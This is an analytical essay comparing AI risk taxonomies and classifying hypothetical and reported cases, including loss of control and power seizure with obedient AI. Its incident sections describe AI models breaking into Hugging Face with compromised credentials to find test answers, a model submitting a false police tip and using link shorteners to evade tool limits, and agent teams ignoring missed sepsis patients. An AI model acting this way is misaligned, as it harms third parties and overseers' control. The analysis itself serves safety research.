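- In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, it overloads a power line because nobody has told it that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AIs, and changing one person or one system would not have prevented them.

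Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what an AI "knows", a word they use very broadly. An AI counts as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason was somewhere in the system or its training, even if the AI could not put it into words. An AI that tells a joke about death to someone without having been told they are at a funeral has made a mistake. If it rejects loan applications because its training left it biased against a minority, it is misaligned. The definition avoids arguments about whether an AI has conscious intentions, but it puts ordinary statistical bias in the same class as an AI plotting against humanity.

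Shah and colleagues stress that the four areas are not a categorisation, since they overlap and may leave cases out. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it escape, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They group risks that call for similar safeguards, and address only misuse and misalignment. They think standard safety engineering can handle most mistakes, and that structural risks, including gradual disempowerment, often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot provide.

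The paper covers AI that performs at least as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work. Yet Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level, and think it plausible that AI research will soon speed itself up. They defend this narrower scope by arguing that abilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research that go into them, so developers can test and improve their safeguards as they go. If abilities do jump suddenly, the risks from superintelligence could arrive before work on them has begun.

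The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, divides risks into three classes. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The report has no separate heading for superintelligence, which fits most closely under loss of control.

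"Malfunction" is an awkward name for that class. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* defines it as AI that fails or operates outside its intended parameters. The second half of that definition could include a superintelligence with the wrong goal, but "malfunction" suggests a broken system, and such an AI is dangerous because it works so well.

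The European Union's scheme has legal consequences. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It concerns only the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. As the Georgetown research centre CSET explains, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, and must also look for others. The four are:

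- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

This list does not sort by responsibility. Its first entry covers both attacks and accidents, so it groups a terrorist with a careless laboratory. The law already requires the company that provides the model to act.

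The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its listed possible sources include self-improvement, deception, power-seeking, and AI that creates other AI without human direction. These make up most of the baseline story, although the definition does not mention superintelligence.

| Scheme | Main classes | Place of superintelligence |
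|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Named, under rogue AIs |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Named, but its new risks left for later |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | No heading; closest to loss of control |
| European Commission | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | Folded into loss of control |

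The term "loss of control" also appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in some AI companies' safety policies, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*. The term's main advantage is that people can agree to prevent loss of control without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in an internal cybersecurity test went onto the internet without being instructed to. They used stolen or compromised credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and looked there for answers to the test. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that a United Nations scientific panel examined the case in a report that September. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which humans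 cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that loss of control could follow when an AI has a misaligned goal, is able to pursue it, and is in surroundings that allow it to. He said that all three conditions had been met in this case. Like the conditions that Barrett and Baum joined by AND, these are points where people could have intervened. Better training might have prevented the misaligned goal, and a more secure test environment might have contained the models even if the training had failed.

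The same incident would fit two of the four classes of Hendrycks and colleagues. The models behaved like rogue AIs, but OpenAI had chosen the test's guardrails, so it was also an organisational failure. In Google DeepMind's scheme, the incident would be misalignment if the models had any internal basis for knowing that OpenAI did not want them to break in.

The term "loss of control" is less helpful for judging how serious a case is. It covers both the attack on Hugging Face, which people eventually stopped, and a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, which they might never be able to stop. The panel warned that stopping one attack does not prove that people can reliably control today's agents, which is a good reason to take the smaller case seriously. But a regulator who plans for incidents of that size would still need a separate plan for an AI that can prevent people from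 switching it off.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

A group could seize power using AI that does exactly what the group asks, without losing control of the AI. For example, a president, a few generals or the heads of an AI company might take over a country, or eventually the world.

Pinker thought an evil genius would probably fail, partly because they would have to recruit a team and trust it to keep the secret. AI could remove much of this difficulty because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a malicious person needs less help from other people as AI automates more tasks. Suppose a plot fails if any member refuses to take part or reports it, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so. If the plot needs 200 people, the chance that none of them does so is less than 2 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 90 per cent.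 Real coups can survive some refusals, but soldiers and officials who refuse orders are an important protection against tyranny, and obedient machines would not provide it.

Older schemes split the danger of a totalitarian seizure of power between two classes. Schemes based on causes classify the seizure as misuse, because people do it on purpose. Yampolskiy's grid, for example, would put a dictator's AI under "on purpose", along with sabotage and fraud. Schemes based on outcomes group totalitarianism with other ruined futures, because it is a lasting state of society. Bostrom did this in 2002 when he classed a permanent, intolerant world government as a "shriek".

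By 2023, concentration of power had become a distinct topic, but none of the schemes compared here makes it a main class. Hendrycks and colleagues listed the use of censorship and mass surveillance to concentrate power irreversibly as a main kind of malicious use. Two years later, Shah and colleagues mentioned the concentration of power in individuals' hands under misuse, but put the risk that AI would make dictatorships more stable under structural risks. The EU's code includes "concentration of power" in a long list of examples for companies to consider, but not among the four risks they must always assess. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister mentions it as one of AI's wider effects, but it has no heading in the report's list of risks.

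Google DeepMind's definitions have a more serious gap. Misuse and misalignment must both go against the developer's intent. If the leaders of an AI company use their own model to seize power, they are the developer, and the model is doing what they want. The harm is not a mistake, because they planned it, and it is not structural, because Shah and colleagues restrict that class to harms that no human or AI intends. The case therefore falls outside all four areas. Their warning that the areas are not exhaustive covers this, but it is a large case to leave out, especially for a company that plans its safety work by these areas.

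A separate class would also make a conflict between safeguards easier to see. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence could cause a catastrophe, but that aligned systems create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, though some approaches could in principle avoid doing so. A company that only tries to make its AI more obedient may reduce the chance that the AI seizes power while making it easier for the company's own leaders to do so.

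Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider good governance essential to reducing the second risk, along with technical measures to control AI and make it more robust. To guard against a coup, governance might ensure that no single person can change which requests a powerful model will carry out, and that outsiders can check whether anyone has. These measures are poorly suited to stopping an ordinary criminal from misusing a chatbot, which is a good argument for separating seizures of power from other misuse.

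### Causes or job descriptions

A critic could object that these four classes reflect how policymakers and companies divide up their work rather than how catastrophes happen. Different departments deal with competition, safety procedures, machine learning and crime, but a single disaster could involve all four. It might begin with a race, continue with a careless test, and end with a rogue AI that hires a criminal.

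Shah and colleagues explicitly group risks by the safeguards they need. Zwetsloot and Dafoe associate the misuse perspective with experts on dangerous technologies, the accident perspective with engineers, and the structural perspective with social scientists and historians. A classification's scope can also depend on who else is working on the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from its 2026 edition, partly to complement the work of the UN panel.

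Sorting this way arguably makes the classes usable, because a security team can work on keeping terrorists away from a model without first deciding whether an AI race, a bad manager or a thief is the deepest cause of the danger. Most of these schemes at least point people towards a safeguard. Tracing every cause before assigning the work would take much longer, and people might still disagree.

The reply is convincing for risks that a department already handles. It is weaker for other risks, because a class can look complete when it covers only the work somebody already does. Google DeepMind has reasons to leave structural risks to governments, and a regulator has reasons to leave technical problems to companies, but a race between companies in several countries might not be handled by either. A plot by a company's own leaders could also go unhandled, since the people responsible for preventing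 misuse would probably work for them. The EU's code partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to look for risks beyond the four it names. For a plot by a company's leaders, someone they could not dismiss would have to run that search.

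## Six cases put through every scheme

A plot by an AI company's leaders fits none of Google DeepMind's four areas, but Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme clearly covers it as malicious use. Classifying the same cases under every scheme shows which gaps are common and which occur in only one.

Four of the six cases are hypothetical. They need a few fixed facts, because a small change of detail can change the class:

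- The conjecture machine turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone. Settling the conjecture is its only final goal, and its programmers expected it to change society but saw no serious danger.
- In the coup, a dozen generals and officials take over one state with AI that does whatever they ask. They bought it from a company that knew nothing of the plan and saw no serious risk.
- The handover is a comfortable version of gradual disempowerment. People live well but permanently lose their say in the economy, and each AI does what its owner asks.
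- In the case of the simulated people, a superintelligence that wishes humanity well creates a trillion of them to study psychology. They suffer, which its builders never foresaw.

The other two cases date from 2026. They did little or no harm, but people recorded them in detail.

### The false murder tip

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks and carried them out on randomly chosen webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and filled in the form. The model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, although the page described no suspect.

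Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid sending forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that Anthropic thought, based on the transcript, that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company said its view might change.

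The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. According to the police timeline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic had ended the testing process responsible and added a check for future tests. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

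Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) uses a small classification that sorts incidents by what Claude did. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a data restriction, or used link-shortening services to evade a limit on its tools. The tip clearly belongs in the form category, but so do two incidents with different causes that Search Engine Journal describes. In one, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but sent the form because it expected another confirmation page. In the other, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. People can easily agree on the category of action, but each of these three incidents would need a different fix.

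### The team that did not check

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine. In the basic team, one agent managed the project and gave one part of the job to each of eight programmer agents, who could not message one another. All nine ran on the same Claude model. The researchers tried five models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

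In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and any patient with sepsis whom the program missed would die. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them would bring the average cost to:

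(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money. The patient records were synthetic, so nobody was in danger.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

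To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read every transcript and record, with quoted evidence, whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix the problem. The Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents in teams saw the problem but left it to another agent, explained it away or ignored it. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Adjusting for the three behaviours cut the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of it.

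This is good evidence that the agents left checking to one another, but it doesn't prove that this caused the gap, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours. On another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for 16 per cent of the gap, and even that could have been chance. The sepsis team is therefore the better test case.

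The remedy also matters for classification. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. In the most reliable arrangement, one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's code, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work.

### The classes side by side

The table uses the later version of any revised scheme, and the author's own classification of a case where there is one. It does not apply rules about how large a harm must be, because they would exclude both recorded cases from most schemes. Where a cell gives alternatives or leaves something open, the case fits several classes.

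| Scheme | Conjecture machine | Coup | Handover | Simulated people | Police tip | Agent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Philosophical or technical failure | None | None | Technical failure | Technical failure | None |
| Bostrom (2013) | Extinction or flawed realization | None | Flawed realization | None | None | None |
| Bostrom (2014) | Infrastructure profusion | None | None | Mind crime | Perverse instantiation | None |
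| Yampolskiy (2015) | Mistake, before deployment | On purpose, after deployment | Independently, after deployment | Builders' mistake or independently | Mistake, before or after deployment | Builders' mistake or independently |
| Barrett and Baum (2016) | Top event | None | None | None | None | None |
| Sotala (2018) | Route left open | None | Gradual shift in power | None | None | None |
| Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) | Singleton with the wrong values | Malevolent owners, stage left open | Many agents, stage left open | None | Human error or AI's bug | Many agents, stage left open |
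| Kenton and colleagues (2022) | Specification gaming, power-seeking | None | None | None | None | Goal misgeneralisation, interacting systems |
| Critch and Russell (2023) | Worse than expected | Worse than expected, or weaponisation | Diffusion of responsibility | Worse than expected | Bigger than expected or wilful indifference | Bigger than expected or wilful indifference |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Rogue AIs | Malicious use | AI race | None | Organisational risks or rogue AIs | Organisational risks |
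| Shah and colleagues (2025) | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural risks | Misalignment or mistake | Misalignment or mistake | Misalignment or mistake |

### The four hypothetical cases

Every scheme has room for the conjecture machine, which is unsurprising because several were written with the story in mind. Eight of the eleven give it one class. Yudkowsky's two categories both fit, because the programmers treated a means as an end and also misjudged what their machine would do. In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, the classification depends on whether the machine itself counts as intelligent life from Earth. Sotala's variables describe how an AI gains power, which the story leaves out. All six conditions in Barrett and Baum's fault tree hold, so the case counts as the top event, but so does every other catastrophe the tree covers.

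Six schemes have no class for the coup. Yudkowsky, Bostrom (in 2014) and Kenton and colleagues all classify faults in the AI's goal or training, and this AI has none. Barrett and Baum, like Sotala, cover only AIs that act against people of their own accord. Bostrom's 2013 scheme covers only permanent losses to humanity as a whole, so the coup would qualify only if the regime spread across the world and never ended.

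The schemes that do place the coup have a class for bad intentions. Turchin and Denkenberger have a column for AI that faithfully serves malevolent people, but the row depends on how powerful the AI is. For Critch and Russell, the class depends on who counts as the creator, as it did with the adapted delivery drone. The coup is "worse than expected" if the creator is the company and weaponisation if the creators are the plotters, though people could argue about whether generals who overthrow their government are acting for the state.

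The handover fits better. Six schemes each give it one class, although two of those classes are awkward matches. Yampolskiy puts AIs that are safe individually but dangerous together under "independently", which is an odd word for an economy that people handed over themselves. Flawed realization applies only if a comfortable life without power is a dismal one, which some readers would deny. Turchin and Denkenberger have three entries that could match: unemployment, an economy that does not need humans, and robots that replace humans. Each belongs to a different stage of the AI's power, and a real handover might pass through all three. Four schemes leave the case out. Barrett and Baum do not count losing control as a catastrophe in itself, and the other three classify faulty goals or training, neither of which is present here.

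Only Bostrom's 2014 scheme has a class designed for the case of the simulated people. Yudkowsky's "technical failure" and Critch and Russell's "worse than expected" both fit because the AI did something its builders did not expect, but neither label would lead anyone to look for simulated victims. Yampolskiy's grid could be used to classify the case by the builders' failure to forbid such simulations or by the AI's own decision to run them. In the scheme of Shah and colleagues, the case is misalignment if the AI knows that the simulated people suffer and a mistake if it doesn't.

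The other six schemes leave out the simulated people, mostly because they cover only what happens to humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger explicitly exclude mind crime. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme has no natural place for it either, because in this case nobody is malicious, careless or racing, and the AI has not turned against its makers.

### The two recorded cases

The police tip fits several classes in each of five schemes, and no other case does so in as many. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, but the test was internal, so we cannot place the mistake before or after deployment in Yampolskiy's grid without a definition of deployment. In Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme, the main contributor could be the people who wrote the instructions or the model that invented a memory. In the scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues, the case would count as both a weak safety procedure and an AI acting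 outside its makers' wishes.

Shah and colleagues would ask what the model "knew". It had the information that it had seen nobody near that street. It is much less clear whether it had any reason to expect a real detective to read the form, and Anthropic's view that the model was writing example content supports classifying the case as a mistake.

Critch and Russell's tree gives the strangest answer, which depends on what counts as the technology. If it is Claude, a false tip in a spam folder is classed as "wilful indifference", because Anthropic expects Claude to affect society greatly, expects substantial risk and intends no harm. If it is the test, the class is "bigger than expected", because nobody expected the test to affect society.

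Perverse instantiation describes the tip fairly well, because Claude carried out an example task on a webpage, as the test required, but in a way nobody wanted. Kenton and colleagues' scheme also requires a path to catastrophe, through either a bid for power or an interaction among many systems, and sending one form is neither. Bostrom's 2013 scheme, Barrett and Baum's tree and Sotala's variables exclude both recorded cases, because humanity suffered no permanent loss and no AI gained power over it.

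The agent team falls outside Yudkowsky's categories and Bostrom's malignant modes because both cover only one AI at a time. Kenton and colleagues found a gap in the literature where goal misgeneralisation combines with interacting systems, and the agent team seems to fill it. A model that checks for safety when working alone can still do so in a team, but in this new situation it keeps to its own part of the job. The fit is imperfect because the training may have rewarded this narrowness. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow their instructions closely.

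Srinivasan and colleagues call the agents' behaviour "diffusion of responsibility", which is also the name of Critch and Russell's type 1. An analyst who classified the case by that name would choose the wrong class, because type 1 requires that no single group of people be primarily accountable for the technology, whereas one company could own and run all nine agents.

The team also looks like a structural risk in the scheme of Shah and colleagues, since the harm comes from interactions among AIs. But their definition covers only harm that changing one system would not have prevented, and giving one agent responsibility for safety prevented much of the harm here. Under their scheme, that makes it misalignment when agents saw patients missed and did nothing, and a mistake when agents never looked. Hendrycks and colleagues' class of organisational risks fits better, if a team of AIs counts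 as an organisation. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, one of the disasters Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate that class.

### Gaps and overlaps

Of the 66 pairings of a case with a scheme, 24 give one class, 17 give several and 25 give none. Barrett and Baum's scheme gives no class for five of the six cases, and the schemes from Bostrom (2013), Sotala, and Kenton and colleagues each give none for four. Each of these four schemes deals with a narrow kind of disaster, so many of their gaps are limits of scope, and are errors only if someone uses the scheme as a complete list of dangers.

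Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme puts four of the six cases in several classes. The schemes of Yampolskiy, of Critch and Russell, and of Shah and colleagues each put three in several classes, and they are the only ones that leave no case out. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme puts the most cases in exactly one class. It does so for four, with one case in several classes and one in none. Its classes are broad, though. Putting the conjecture machine under "Rogue AIs", for example, doesn't indicate whether to fix its goal, limit its resources or keep it confined.

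More information would remove some of the overlaps. An analyst who knew how the conjecture machine gained power could place it in Sotala's table, and one who knew how capable the plotters' AI was could choose a row for the coup. The police tip is harder to classify, even though its date, wording and the model's instructions are all public. Five schemes still allow more than one answer, because they don't define deployment, creator or knowledge precisely enough, or because their classes overlap.

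### Whether people sort alike

Another analyst would probably fill in some of these cells differently. How many depends on how consistently people apply the definitions, which researchers have measured for ordinary AI incidents.

Simple percentages can mislead, because two people sometimes agree by luck. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

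Two people who guess among four equally common classes will agree a quarter of the time. If they agree on 70 per cent of cases, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.60. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, and researchers conventionally want it to be at least 0.80.

High agreement is possible when the classes are narrow and the rules are detailed. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 service incidents into four technical causes, such as infrastructure failures. The researchers first tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, settled the disagreements and rewrote the rules. When they later had 31 of the 156 incidents labelled again, kappa was 0.89. Nobody has tested and revised rules in this way for the coup or the handover.

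In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two coders sorted cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Their agreement was high on average (alpha 0.94) but low for AI used in recruitment (alpha 0.43). One coder had put dismissals decided by AI under recruitment, and the other had put them under supervision.

The most relevant result comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), whose coders compared their answers on 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Agreement was acceptable on what kind of harm occurred but only moderate (below 0.80) on how the system failed, so the paper treats its findings about failure modes as provisional. This favours schemes that sort by outcome, although classifying an outcome as a "flawed realization" requires a value judgement that classifying most everyday harms does not.

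Causes are hard to agree on partly because the reports rarely establish them. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), experts labelled 41 cases from the AI Incident Database. They gave an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident and marked 51 per cent of all their labels as only "potential". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that such uncertainty is unavoidable.

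Letting coders choose several labels avoids forcing a doubtful choice, but their labels still differ. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people labelled five security incidents, and their labels overlapped by 0.71 on average, roughly as if two people had used seven labels between them and shared five. ChatGPT's labels overlapped with theirs by about 0.55. Five incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and AI models have improved greatly since then. Still, the MIT incident figures depend on a language model's classifications, and this result is a reason to check those against people's.

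Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for any of the eleven schemes in the table. Researchers could run one by giving twenty people the same written scenarios, such as the seven takeover stories that Clarke and Martin compared, and counting how often they chose the same class. Each scenario would need two versions, one with the training history and the builders' expectations and one without, to separate disagreement about the definitions from disagreement about the facts.
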